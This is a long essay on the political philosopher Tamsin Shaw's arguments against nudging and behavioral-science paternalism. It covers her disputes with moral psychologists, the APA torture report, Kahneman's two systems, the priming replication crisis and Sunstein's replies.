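# Tamsin Shaw on nudging, persuasive technology and autonomy

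## Nudges, autonomy and Shaw's first dispute with psychologists, 2007 to 2016

Tamsin Shaw is a political philosopher at New York University. She took her doctorate at Cambridge, taught at Princeton, and wrote a book on Nietzsche and the authority of the modern state. She then turned to essays on how governments, armies and technology companies use the behavioral sciences. She argues that these institutions use behavioral science to steer people instead of treating them as able to weigh reasons. She has never set out this argument as a formal theory, so readers have to reconstruct parts of it from her reviews.

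Much of the case concerns nudging. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behavior without forbidding options or much changing economic incentives. They use the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which people choose, including its defaults, order and wording. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it forbids an option.

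The usual example is automatic enrollment in a pension plan. At many American companies, new workers used to have to sign up if they wanted to join the 401(k), a retirement savings account. Under automatic enrollment, the employer signs them up and they have to act to leave. Workers have the same options either way, but Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, report dramatic increases in enrollment after employers changed the default. According to *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, 40 percent of private industry workers in the United States now participate in such plans, and a 2022 law requires automatic enrollment in most newly established 401(k) plans. The effect on savings is more modest. In nine plans that Laibson and Beshears (2024) examined with their coauthors, automatic enrollment raised long-run saving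 by 0.6 percent of income, partly because workers change jobs and withdraw much of the money when they leave.

Libertarian paternalism is Sunstein and Thaler's name for the doctrine behind such policies. It is paternalistic because it holds that private and public institutions may try to influence people's behavior for those people's own good, even when nobody else stands to gain or lose, and libertarian because people must stay free to opt out. The 2008 book adds the condition that the policy should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves," as quoted in *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a set of Pomona College course notes.

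Sunstein and Thaler support the doctrine with the case of a cafeteria director whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. Some food has to come first. The director could arrange the food at random, arrange it to make the customers fat or to leave them best off, or try to give them what they would have picked on their own. Sunstein and Thaler think the last option is often impossible, because customers whose choices depend on the order of the food have no settled preference for her to follow. They address autonomy in a footnote, saying that it has claims of its own but that in cases like these it would be "fanatical" to treat autonomy, in the form of freedom of choice, as a trump over good consequences. The phrase "in the form of freedom of choice" matters because philosophers usually mean more than that by autonomy.

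### Autonomy in Kant and Mill

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) roughly distinguishes freedom, which is the ability to act, from autonomy, or self-government, which depends on whether the desires and values that move a person are her own or were produced by someone else's manipulation. The worker in the automatic plan is free, since she can opt out whenever she likes, but that does not settle whether she governs herself in the matter of her pension.

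Immanuel Kant gave the stricter of the two classic reasons for valuing autonomy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the will sets its own guiding principles rather than taking them from political leaders, pastors or society. These principles cannot depend on anyone's particular desires, so everybody must be able to adopt them. The capacity to set them does not depend on anything particular about a person either, so each of us owes respect to everyone who has it. Guyer (2004), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, reads Kant as making human freedom an end in itself, expressed in dealings between people by the possibility of consenting freely to what others do. On this view, paternalism is objectionable even when it works, because the paternalist has judged that another adult cannot decide how to pursue her own good.

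John Stuart Mill did not use the word "autonomy" in *On Liberty* (1859), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes, but readers widely take self-determination to be his concern. He valued it because he held that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only in making choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He allowed that someone might be guided along a good path without using any of them, which comes close to describing a successful nudge. But he asked what would then be that person's "comparative worth as a human being".

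For Mill, self-direction is part of well-being, so its loss can be small, and a large enough benefit could presumably outweigh it. A single default on a pension form is unlikely to stunt anybody. The Kantian objection does not weaken in the same way when the intervention is small, but it faces another difficulty, because most workers might well consent to the default if anyone asked them.

### Nietzsche and the state's authority

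Shaw's first book, *Nietzsche's Political Skepticism* (2007), is about a different threat to independent judgment. She attributes to Nietzsche a problem that arises once religion no longer gives a society its shared moral beliefs. A state needs people to accept its authority as rightful, and a modern state has enormous power over what people believe. It can therefore produce the beliefs it appeals to when it claims to be legitimate. Shaw calls this political self-justification. If she is right, citizens' belief in their government's legitimacy does not show that the government is legitimate, because the state could have produced that belief whether or not it was legitimate.

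On Shaw's reading, an independent moral standard would not resolve Nietzsche's skepticism, even if one existed and philosophers could know it. Secular societies have no recognized moral experts, so most people could not tell the true standard from a false one, and the philosophers' knowledge would make no political difference. Nietzsche wants stable political authority and also wants people to remain free to form their own values, but he cannot see how to have both.

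Brian Leiter, a philosopher at the University of Chicago who has written extensively on Nietzsche, thinks Nietzsche did not hold this view. In his review of *Nietzsche's Political Skepticism*, Leiter counts nine citations of a single section of *Human, All Too Human*, and finds that the section mostly describes how religion helps governments survive. He sees the worry about legitimacy more clearly in Jacob Burckhardt, Nietzsche's colleague at Basel. He also reads Nietzsche as denying that there are any moral truths, in which case Nietzsche could hardly have worried that the public fails to recognize them. Leiter nonetheless called the book the best he had read on Nietzsche's political theory. His objections concern whether the view was Nietzsche's, so the problem of the self-justifying state remains for anyone who thinks that legitimacy depends on what citizens freely judge.

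One possible interpretation is that Shaw's later essays continue the book. In 2007 she described societies without recognized moral experts, and in 2016 she described a profession that seemed to her to be putting itself forward for that role. In the 2016 dispute, however, she mentions Nietzsche as a philosopher who valued moral psychology and does not connect the dispute with the legitimacy of states.

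### "The Psychologists Take Power"

Shaw's essay of that title appeared in The New York Review of Books on February 25, 2016. It reviews recent books on the psychology of morality, and nudging is not its subject. Shaw asked whether understanding how people make moral judgments qualifies anyone to say which judgments are correct.

Shaw begins with the behaviorist B.F. Skinner, who hoped in 1971 that "technologies of behavior" could end famine and war. Skinner wanted people to think of human beings as organisms whose behavior changes when someone alters their surroundings, rather than as autonomous agents. When critics objected in the name of freedom, he had no real moral defense, and in Shaw's view he could not plausibly claim to be a moral expert. She thinks people have taken such claims seriously only more recently, and that the prestige of neuroscience has much to do with it.

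Her main example is the work of Joshua Greene. In 2001 Greene, then a graduate student in philosophy, and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen scanned people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. They inferred that moral judgment involves two processes, one fast and largely emotional and the other slow and deliberate, much like the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System One and System Two. Greene's evolutionary explanation was that early humans faced violence at close quarters and developed quick reactions to it, whereas harm at a distance doesn't trigger these reactions, so people can weigh the consequences. He concluded that the slow process is the better moral guide, and he took this to support utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's welfare.

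Shaw calls the evolutionary account unverifiable. Her principal objection comes from the philosopher Selim Berker, and it would hold even if the account were true. One can set out Greene's inference like this:

1. The fast process responds to personal factors, such as whether one would have to harm the victim with one's own hands.
2. Personal factors are morally irrelevant.
3. Therefore people should not rely on the judgments that the fast process produces.

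Brain scans could at most support the first premise. The second is a disputed moral claim that Greene brings to the experiment, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Someone who thinks it matters morally whether one kills a person directly could accept every scan and still trust the fast process.

Most of the other authors reject Greene's utilitarianism and present themselves as keeping to what science can prove. Shaw replies that they too rely on a moral theory, though a thinner one. In *The Righteous Mind*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt advises American liberals, who he says care mostly about suffering, to appreciate the wider range of moral concerns that conservatives have, so that the two sides can cooperate. This advice assumes that cooperation should take precedence over the values on which they differ. Shaw finds the same assumption in Steven Pinker, who explains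 moral reasoning by the interchangeability of perspectives and by exchanges that benefit both parties. She also finds it in Paul Bloom, who sets aside Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to distant strangers because no plausible evolutionary theory would yield such duties. She calls the assumption Hobbesian, after Thomas Hobbes, because it makes avoiding conflict the first priority. She says that none of these authors argues for it. It needs an argument, since a group can keep the peace on terms that are unjust to some of its members.

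Shaw agrees that reasoned deliberation should often override an immediate emotional reaction. She concludes that psychological expertise can serve good or bad ends, and that people have to decide which ends to pursue through moral reflection, which they cannot hand over to a profession.

Applying Shaw's argument to nudging takes some reconstruction, but the connection is fairly direct. A choice architect who wants to make people better off needs to know how defaults work, and psychologists can help with that. The architect also needs a view of what "better off" means, and on Shaw's argument psychologists have no special standing to supply one. Sunstein and Thaler require that nudges make people better off by their own judgment, which looks like an attempt to avoid relying on anyone else's view.

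### The dispute over the argument

Haidt and Pinker replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in April 2016. They agreed with Shaw that it is "indeed a fallacy" to think that expertise in psychology qualifies someone to determine right and wrong, but denied that any of the authors had committed it. Pinker had distinguished morality from the human moral sense in print. Haidt had described his book as descriptive almost to the end. Greene had asked in one section whether science delivers the moral truth and answered no. Bloom told them that the point was too obvious to write down.

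This objection does apply to Shaw's essay, because she wrote as if the authors claimed a special authority but quoted none of them doing so. It does not answer her charge that they assume a moral norm without arguing for it. An author can say he is only describing and still give advice, as Haidt does when he counsels liberals. Haidt and Pinker replied that Shaw had misunderstood the technical term "cooperation." Biologists use it for organisms acting together for mutual benefit, and psychologists study it to explain how trust or guilt might have evolved, without making it the test of what is moral. The two also pointed out that Pinker links the interchangeability of perspectives to the Golden Rule and to Kant. This is a good defense of Pinker, since a principle of impartiality demands more than avoiding conflict, but a weaker defense of Haidt.

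The philosopher Peter Levine, who thought Shaw's essay important but too compressed, offered another version of the point about hidden assumptions, one that does not depend on what anyone means by cooperation. He argued that nobody can study "moral" impulses without first deciding which impulses count as moral. Evolution may have given us greed as well as altruism, and a scientist who called greed a virtue would be making a moral mistake, not a scientific one. Haidt likewise needs a moral argument for listing authority and sanctity among the moral values, and it is not enough that many people hold them dear.

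Haidt and Pinker's other main claim was that facts about intuitions help us evaluate them. People once felt revulsion at interracial marriage and vaccination, and took the feeling for moral insight. Haidt and Pinker considered research into the origins and triggers of such feelings highly relevant to deciding which to discount. Shaw answered in The New York Review of Books that people made these large moral corrections "without the help of fMRIs." After they reasoned about homosexuality or slavery, their gut reactions came to seem wrong, while revulsion at child abuse still seems right. She argued that in each case we judge whether the feeling is appropriate by reasoning about the thing itself, and that nobody has shown that costly neuroscience research adds a further relevant insight.

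Here she claims too much. People once managed without the research, which shows that it is not necessary but leaves open whether it is useful. In *Can Psychologists Tell Us Anything About Morality?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosophers John Doris, Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich accept that no statement of fact strictly entails a statement about what people ought to do. But they insist that facts still bear on such questions, as the health effects of smoking bear on what to do about tobacco companies. One of their examples is disgust, which some writers have treated as a form of moral wisdom that arguments cannot express. Daniel Kelly's synthesis of thirty years of research suggests that disgust grew out of mechanisms for avoiding poison and parasites, and that it still responds to cues of contamination that people learn from their culture. This gives anyone who already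 thinks such cues morally irrelevant a new reason to distrust disgust.

The argument has the same form as Greene's inference, with an empirical premise and a moral one. Berker's objection shows that the empirical premise is never enough by itself to establish a moral conclusion, but Kelly's case shows that it can help support one when nearly everybody accepts the moral premise. Kelly's case therefore refutes Shaw's suggestion that the research adds nothing to moral evaluation. Her narrower thesis, that psychological expertise confers no moral authority, still stands, and Haidt and Pinker agree with it.

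### The dispute over torture

Much of the essay concerns the Hoffman report of July 2015, which the American Psychological Association commissioned from the lawyer David Hoffman. As Shaw summarizes it, association officials colluded with the Defense Department and the CIA and loosened the association's ethical guidelines on interrogation, with military funding as an apparent motive. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, two psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogation program, drew on "learned helplessness," Martin Seligman's finding that dogs become passive after shocks they cannot escape. Seligman also founded the Positive Psychology movement, to which several of the authors under review had links. Shaw took the episode to show that a norm of cooperation alone gives people little guidance under pressure.

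Haidt and Pinker accepted that some of the association's leaders seemed to have subverted its procedures. They called the rest guilt by association, because Bloom and Haidt taught one weekend a year in a course on Positive Psychology, Pinker had sat on an advisory panel, and none of this connected them with torture. Shaw had written that it was "easy to imagine" such psychologists dismissing a colleague's revulsion at torture as an unreliable gut response. Haidt and Pinker asked the seven psychologists she had discussed, and all seven said they would not. Shaw replied that she had not meant to assign blame and was asking whether this school's approach to morality encourages the self-examination the profession needed. The question is reasonable, but the Hoffman report contains little that helps answer it. Pinker's book came out in 2011 and Haidt's in 2012, years after the events, and Shaw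 offers no evidence that the officials acted on a theory about cooperation.

Seligman wrote separately to deny that he had assisted torture in any way. He said that he had spoken to Mitchell and others only about how captured Americans could resist it, and that he first heard the CIA might be using torture when he read a magazine article, which Shaw dates to July 2005. Shaw found this extraordinary, because members of the CIA, not the military, had invited him to lecture, and newspapers had been reporting on coercive interrogation since April 2002. Hoffman's team thought it would have been difficult not to suspect the CIA's purpose, but wrote that it lacked the information to know what Seligman knew or thought. It is therefore reasonable to question what he should have asked at the time, but the record does not establish that he knowingly helped.

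Leiter admired Shaw's work on Nietzsche but sided slightly with the psychologists. In *Moral philosophy and empirical psychology*, a blog post of March 2016, he called her essay "unfair and misleading" and a slippery kind of guilt by association. He also described Greene's work as spectacularly confused and said that Haidt and Pinker both misjudge the philosophical import of their own results, which is much of what Shaw had argued. Doris, Machery and Stich made a similar complaint about the torture material, saying that to dismiss psychology because a few psychologists took part in the program is like dismissing Nietzsche scholars because some Nazis admired Nietzsche. These criticisms count against Shaw's use of the scandal but not against her objection to Greene, since neither of his premises concerns how psychologists behaved after 2001. Levine conceded that the point about torture "may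 be a bit of an ad hominem," but added that the attempt to make moral psychology strictly empirical would still need challenging even if every psychologist behaved well.

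## Shaw's 2017 case against libertarian paternalism

Shaw addressed nudging directly in "Invisible Manipulators of Your Mind," published in *The New York Review of Books* in April 2017. The essay reviews *The Undoing Project*, Michael Lewis's book about the friendship between the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Lewis tells a story of progress in which the two men discovered that people's errors of judgment follow patterns, and others then used those patterns to help people live better. Shaw replies that anyone who can predict an error can also exploit it, and she doubts that even the helpful uses leave people as free as their designers suppose.

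### Heuristics and the two systems

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works but sometimes leads to a predictable mistake. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, describe a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked people whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In a large sample of undergraduates without statistical training, 86 percent chose the second.

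That answer breaks a basic rule of probability, that A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. If five of a hundred women who fit the description are bank tellers, then at most five are feminist bank tellers, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve interviewed Kahneman in 2006 and summarizes his explanation in *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?* (2009). People replace the hard question of how probable a description is with the easier question of how much it resembles Linda.

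In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman attributed such errors to the interaction between the fast, automatic System One and the slow, deliberate System Two. Jamie Martin, reviewing Lewis's book for the London Review of Books, gives the example that System One can complete 2 + 2, but 17 × 24 takes System Two. Deliberate thought can correct a first impression, but it takes effort and people often skip it. This explains why defaults have so much power over pension saving. Workers tend to leave things as they are, which kept them out of the plan when they had to sign up and keeps them in once the employer has enrolled them.

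### The argument and its premises

Shaw raises her objections in the course of the review and does not arrange them as a single argument. They fit together roughly as follows:

1. Behavioral techniques change what people do by acting on emotions and unconscious biases, not by giving them information and arguments.
2. Sunstein and Thaler hold that such influence is neither manipulative nor coercive if it tends to make people better off by their own judgment and leaves them free to choose otherwise.
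3. Behavioral influence can also shape people's preferences and their ideas of well-being, so their own judgment does not reliably protect them.
4. People who are unaware of an influence are free to resist it only in theory.
5. The techniques will not stay in the hands of well-meaning officials.
6. Steering people by nonrational means wears down their capacity to think critically about their society.
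7. Therefore Sunstein and Thaler's two conditions do not make libertarian paternalism safe for autonomy, and behavioral science would do better to strengthen people's judgment than to work around it.

Shaw's opening premise fits defaults better than nudges in general. An employer who changes a default gives workers no new reason to save. But one of Shaw's examples of a nudge is a vivid reminder of a likely danger, which can counter people's tendency to fear whatever comes most easily to mind, as many feared terrorism after September 11. When such a reminder is true and relevant, it does give people a reason. To keep the premise, Shaw would have to limit it to techniques that work equally well whether or not the person has good reason to go along. A pension default is one of these, since workers who would do better to pay off their debts would also stay enrolled.

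Shaw's doubts about the phrase "as judged by themselves" start from Kahneman's later research on happiness. Kahneman argued that people are poor judges of their own well-being, partly because they may remember an experience as more enjoyable than they reported at the time. The World Well-Being Project at the University of Pennsylvania combines this kind of psychology with large amounts of personal data. Its guiding idea, as Shaw describes it, is that researchers need not rely on people's faulty judgments about what will make them happy. She worries about people who design ways to influence others and also try to influence what kind of happiness they seek. Suppose an employer first persuaded its workers that a good life is a thrifty one and then enrolled them in a savings plan. The workers would judge themselves better off, but the employer would have helped produce that judgment. Shaw found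 a similar problem in Nietzsche, that of a state that produces the beliefs it appeals to, although she does not make the comparison.

The objection shows that people's later approval is not enough to justify a nudge, but not that ordinary nudges change anyone's values. Shaw cites no government nudge that did. A worker who wanted to save but never got around to it before her employer enrolled her can judge the default by her earlier wish to save, which the default did not create. The objection is stronger when people had no settled preference beforehand, as Sunstein and Thaler say of the customers in their cafeteria example.

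Shaw's objection about awareness comes from a 2008 meeting where Thaler and Kahneman spoke to technology executives. Thaler described choices that people could reverse with one click. Kahneman recommended priming, which means influencing people through cues whose effect they do not notice, and mentioned smiley faces flashed on a screen too quickly for anyone to see. Shaw argues that people cannot make much use of their freedom to resist an influence they do not know about. Her argument is convincing about the smiley faces but less so about a pension default, because the worker can read the form and will see the deduction on her pay slip. She may not realize that inertia is keeping her in the plan, but she knows that she is in it and can find out how to leave. The strength of the objection therefore depends a good deal on whether hidden cues change behavior.

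Shaw calls it "hopelessly quaint" to imagine that only benign officials will use these tools. Frank Babetski, a CIA analyst, recommended *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to intelligence officers and explained that successful deception relies on the target's biases. In Afghanistan, the British officers Andrew Mackay and Steve Tatham applied Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people care more about avoiding losses than making gains. They concluded that the benefit of rebuilding a dam was too remote to reduce insurgent activity and that they had to offer something more immediate. Shaw adds that nobody can tell how well such methods worked on a population that also faced tanks and drones. Her other examples include political consultants and technology companies.

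These cases are a good argument for regulation but a weaker one against pension defaults, because the CIA could still use Kahneman's book if every employer abandoned automatic enrollment. Shaw answers that the benevolent uses and the science behind them make all of these techniques look legitimate. She may be right, but she also points out that governments, religions and artists have used many of them for centuries.

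Shaw's main example of a well-meaning official seems to contain a mistake. After describing automatic enrollment, the best-known nudge, she writes that this is "exactly what Cass Sunstein did" as head of the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Obama appointed him in 2009, as Martin notes in the London Review of Books, but Sunstein and Thaler had already reported private American employers' results with automatic enrollment in 2003. The sentence that Shaw quotes from Lewis also places the change "during the 2000s." Sunstein promoted the practice as a scholar, but he cannot have introduced it from the White House. Shaw may have meant only that he devised nudges of this general kind, which is how her next sentence reads.

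The charge that nudging wears down critical thinking would apply even if the official doing it were perfectly honest. Shaw holds that people cannot examine an influence they cannot see, so as more of social life depends on hidden influence, citizens understand less about why things happen. Mill had a similar fear for a different reason, because he thought judgment weakens when people do not exercise it. An employer who announces and explains a default answers Shaw's worry about hidden influence but not Mill's worry about disuse. Both worries are plausible, but Shaw cites no study comparing the reasoning of people who live with many nudges and people who live with few, so the claim that nudging wears down critical thinking is for now a conjecture.

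### Cohen and the two meanings of "intuition"

Shaw also thinks the psychology behind nudging rests on a confusion. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen criticized Kahneman and Tversky in "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?" Shaw draws on this paper to argue that nobody can reason without relying on intuition.

For Kahneman, an intuition is a snap judgment, identified by how quickly and effortlessly it comes to mind. Shaw says philosophers are often concerned instead with the judgments on which justification finally rests. For example, if everyone at a company is in the plan and Maria works there, then Maria is in the plan. Someone asked why this follows can cite a general rule, but applying the rule to Maria takes another inference of the same sort. At some point people have to accept the step because they find it self-evident. The same is true of the principle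 that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Slow, careful reasoning depends on such intuitions throughout, so Shaw concludes that one cannot simply assign intuition to System One and deliberation to System Two. *Intuition in Kahneman and Tversky's psychology of rationality* (2014) supports her distinction by contrasting the fast, automatic cognitions Kahneman and Tversky describe with the immediate grasp of logical principles that Aristotle and Descartes regarded as a source of knowledge.

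Cohen's own argument was more ambitious. Stich (1985) explains in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that, for Cohen, the rules of good reasoning are an idealized summary of people's intuitions about particular inferences. A psychologist describing the human ability to reason must start from the same intuitions, and so will arrive at the same rules. On this view, experiments can reveal lapses of memory or attention but never a defect in the underlying ability, just as a slip of the tongue does not show that the speaker's grammar is faulty. Cohen described these intuitions as "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge, which sounds rather like System One. He therefore separates snap judgments from foundational intuitions less sharply than Shaw suggests, and a single judgment can be both.

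Kahneman answered in *Who shall be the arbiter of our intuitions?* (1981), from which Shaw quotes the line "people often find inconsistent intuitions appealing." When two intuitions conflict, people have to deliberate to decide between them, so intuition cannot be beyond rational criticism. Voorhoeve describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that produced such a conflict. Subjects imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs. The researchers described the same programs in two ways. When subjects were told that one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody, most chose the certain program. When they were told that 400 people would die under the first program and that there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die under the second, most chose the gamble.

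Shaw's complaint that Kahneman never took account of what philosophers mean by intuition is too strong. In their 1982 paper, which cites Cohen, Kahneman and Tversky distinguish three senses of the word, one of which covers rules that people follow in their normal conduct, as native speakers follow grammar. When Voorhoeve asked him about the considered judgments that philosophers use, Kahneman replied that even intuitions that seem self-evidently correct lead to contradictions once people generalize from them. But Shaw is right that this argument does not discredit the laws of logic. Two conflicting judgments are a problem only for someone who already accepts that contradictory statements cannot both be true. Kahneman's reply to Cohen depends on that principle, and he could not test the principle by the same method without assuming it.

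This objection leaves most of the two-systems model intact. Kahneman allows that the systems constantly interact, so he can accept that deliberation starts from intuitions and still maintain that some thinking is quick and some is laborious. Shaw's claim that the assumption of two discrete systems "cannot be sustained" goes further than her argument supports. She has good grounds to reject only the idea that deliberation can assess intuitions without depending on them.

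Shaw also objects that psychologists cannot accuse someone of misjudging a probability unless the person means by "probable" what probability theory means by it. Kahneman and Tversky had tried to check this by showing people the argument that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because the probability of two things together must be smaller than the probability of one. Among psychology graduate students, 83 percent accepted the argument, so those who had chosen the feminist bank teller had probably made a mistake by their own standards. Only 43 percent of untrained undergraduates accepted it. Some of the rest may have misunderstood the rule, and some may have meant something else by "probable".

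Collins reports in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and longtime critic of Kahneman and Tversky, has argued that many of these biases vanish when researchers state the problems as frequencies instead of probabilities. This fits Shaw's view that psychologists could redescribe some biases so that they no longer look irrational. But it does little to ease worries about manipulation, because if people's answers change with the wording, whoever chooses the wording has some power over those answers, whether or not they count as errors.

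Shaw's deeper objection to the model is political. She argues that it lets experts, algorithms and nudges appear as a System Two that institutions implement "from above" to free individuals from their System One. Kahneman and Tversky's own results suggest why officials do not quite deserve that role. When the two statements about Linda appeared in a list of eight, more than 80 percent of the statistically trained students still made the same error as the untrained ones.

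There is still a case for deferring to experts, and much of it comes from Stich. He argues against Cohen that people probably differ in their underlying ability to reason, and that an inference is not valid just because most people would make it. Most people seem to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and we say that they reason badly. On questions like this we trust specialists in the relevant kind of reasoning. But their authority does not extend to what people should aim for, a point Shaw had made about psychologists in 2016. A statistician can tell a worker how likely she is to reach ninety, but not how much she should give up at thirty to be comfortable at that age.

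### The evidence on priming

Shaw thought that if these objections were correct, many of the experiments in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* would be impossible to replicate, and she cited evidence of replication problems. The objections are less closely connected to replication than she implies, because an experiment can give the same result every time even if psychologists have misdescribed what it measures. The problem with the priming studies was more ordinary. Researchers ran small experiments and published mainly the successes.

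The best-known of them is John Bargh's. In 1996 he and two colleagues reported that students who unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", then walked down a hallway more slowly. Kahneman told readers of his book that "disbelief is not an option." In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect with a larger sample. In a second experiment they found it only when they had led the experimenters to expect slow walking.

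Shaw relies on a broader assessment by Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*. They estimated the power of 31 studies from the priming chapter, meaning each study's chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The median was 57 percent, so about 18 of the 31 should have succeeded. All 31 did, which strongly suggests that failures were missing from the published record. To correct for this, they subtracted the 43-point gap between the actual and expected success rates from the estimated power. This left a score of 14, for which they gave the chapter an F. Shaw reports that the chapters assessed by then averaged a C-minus, and that Kahneman and Tversky's own research got good grades.

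In a comment on the blog post dated February 14, Kahneman (2017) accepted the post's basic conclusions and said that he had placed too much faith in underpowered studies. He saw the irony, since his first paper with Tversky had warned researchers against trusting small samples. He still believed that priming cues could influence people's actions, sometimes without their awareness, but no longer thought the effects were as large and robust as his chapter had suggested. In a comment below Kahneman's, the psychologist Jeff Bowers pointed out that the effects of subliminal cues last only seconds, which makes it hard to see how they could govern behavior for long.

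The evidence since then has mostly gone against priming. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications. Teams that included an author of the original study succeeded in 12 of their 18 attempts. Independent teams succeeded in none of their 52, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. In another classic experiment, people who unscrambled hostile sentences rated a man named Donald about 3 points more hostile on a 0-to-10 scale. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* put the difference at 0.08 points, after 26 replications with more than 7,000 participants.

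Defenders of priming rely chiefly on *Priming Behavior* (2023), in which Dai, Yang and colleagues pooled 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which would be respectable if the studies were a fair sample. In Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), Schimmack objects that only three of the 224 reports behind the average mentioned preregistration (fixing research plans in advance), and that the preregistered studies showed essentially no effect. He also notes that 84 percent of the measured effects came from cues people could see. Hardly anyone disputes that visible cues affect behavior, so the average is weak evidence about hidden influence.

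The dispute over priming has not quite ended. In *A final word on train wrecks*, defenders concede that the field had problems but maintain that experiments in which each participant sees several different primes give robust results. According to Replication Index's *Experimental Social Psychology is Not a True Science* (2026), Iso-Ahola cited an older meta-analysis to defend priming as late as 2025. But Schimmack calls the field "practically dead" in Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), and few researchers still work on the classic experiments.

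This outcome helps Shaw against Kahneman but weakens her case against nudging. If hidden cues have little effect, fewer people are unable to resist an influence because they cannot detect it. She anticipated part of this difficulty, writing that propagandists can use techniques that work without having a correct theory of why they work. Automatic enrollment, for example, is done openly, and it raised participation in pension plans whether or not the research on priming holds up.

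### Public education as an alternative

Shaw's alternative takes up only a few sentences at the end of the essay. She would like behavioral science to help public education develop everyone's critical faculties, so that people learn to overcome their biases instead of having others work around them. She notes that this has received comparatively little attention outside programs against extremism, and she fears that the pressure to exploit biases may already be too strong. The proposal avoids most of her own objections, because teachers who argue openly give their students reasons, and the students can use what they learn to challenge the teacher.

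It is uncertain how well education would work. Kahneman and Tversky asked squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most said it made no difference, but nearly all changed their minds when told that flukes are less likely in a longer game, as in a larger sample. Training also helped on the Linda problem when the two statements appeared side by side. Only 50 percent of the graduate students got it wrong, compared with 86 percent of the undergraduates. The advantage disappeared when the statements were part of a longer list. Education seems to help people recognize a mistake more than it helps them avoid one they have no reason to suspect.

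Kahneman told Voorhoeve that education can change some intuitions. His example was a survey in Canada, where people thought it deeply immoral for insurers to charge drivers more for living in areas with many accidents. He thought people could be trained to see their objection as a mistake, because the premium should match the risk. Shaw would have reason to disagree. Whether drivers should pay for their risk or only for their own conduct is a moral question, and a course that trained people out of one answer would steer them as surely as a default does. The education she has in mind would have to present the arguments for both answers and let students decide.

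## How defenders of nudging answer the argument

Neither Thaler nor Sunstein appears to have replied to Shaw in print. Sunstein's *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018) discusses seven objections and answers the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron by name, but does not mention Shaw. The index of Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) has no entry for her, but it has none for Thaler or Kahneman either, so the omission means little. But Sunstein and other defenders have answered arguments very like hers.

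### Unavoidable defaults and cheap exits

Sunstein's broadest reply is that nobody can avoid choice architecture. In *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, a chapter of the 2025 book, he calls it pointless to object to nudging as such, because governments, companies and even the weather inevitably nudge people. Contract law, for instance, needs rules for matters the parties forgot to settle. *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, a rejoinder to Waldron, asks whether people who don't want the government to organize things in ways that are good for them would prefer ways that are bad for them.

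The claim that defaults are inevitable answers anyone who opposes all of them, but Shaw objects only to steering people by nonrational means. Unlike the weather, an employer may steer people on purpose, picking a default precisely because workers will not get around to changing it. The employer could instead make every new worker answer yes or no, which Sunstein calls active choosing. He and Thaler recommended it for organ donation. Sunstein favors defaults where people lack the time or expertise to choose, and he suggests weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from mistakes. This is a sensible way to argue for a particular default, but it no longer relies on inevitability.

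Defenders of nudging answer Shaw's worry about who will use these tools by saying that opting out is easy. In a 2013 review of *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly's defense of outright bans, for The New York Review of Books, Sunstein argued that freedom of choice protects people against the mistakes of even well-motivated officials. He has since added that anyone who distrusts government should worry first about mandates, which don't let people opt out. But a default works because most people don't opt out. Sunstein and Thaler joke about a "yeah, whatever" heuristic, and a worker who accepts a good plan in that spirit will accept a bad one too, so the option to leave protects only those who notice the mistake.

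The economist Robert Sugden criticizes the condition that nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves." He argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the phrase and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. Sunstein replied that he and Thaler never meant the condition to rebut the charge of paternalism. They accept a mild paternalism and use the condition to limit what paternalists may aim at. He compares a nudge to a GPS device, which finds the best route to wherever the driver wants to go. But the driver enters the destination, whereas an employer who enrolls a new worker in a pension plan has to guess what she wants. That guess will usually be right, but the comparison does not rebut Shaw's harder case, in which the influence also changes what people want.

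### Publicity, disclosure and approval

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a rule from the philosopher John Rawls that a government may not choose any policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. They use it to reject subliminal advertising. The rule answers part of Shaw's objection about awareness, but it is weaker than she would want, because officials can satisfy it by having a defense ready, even if they never tell people that they are being nudged.

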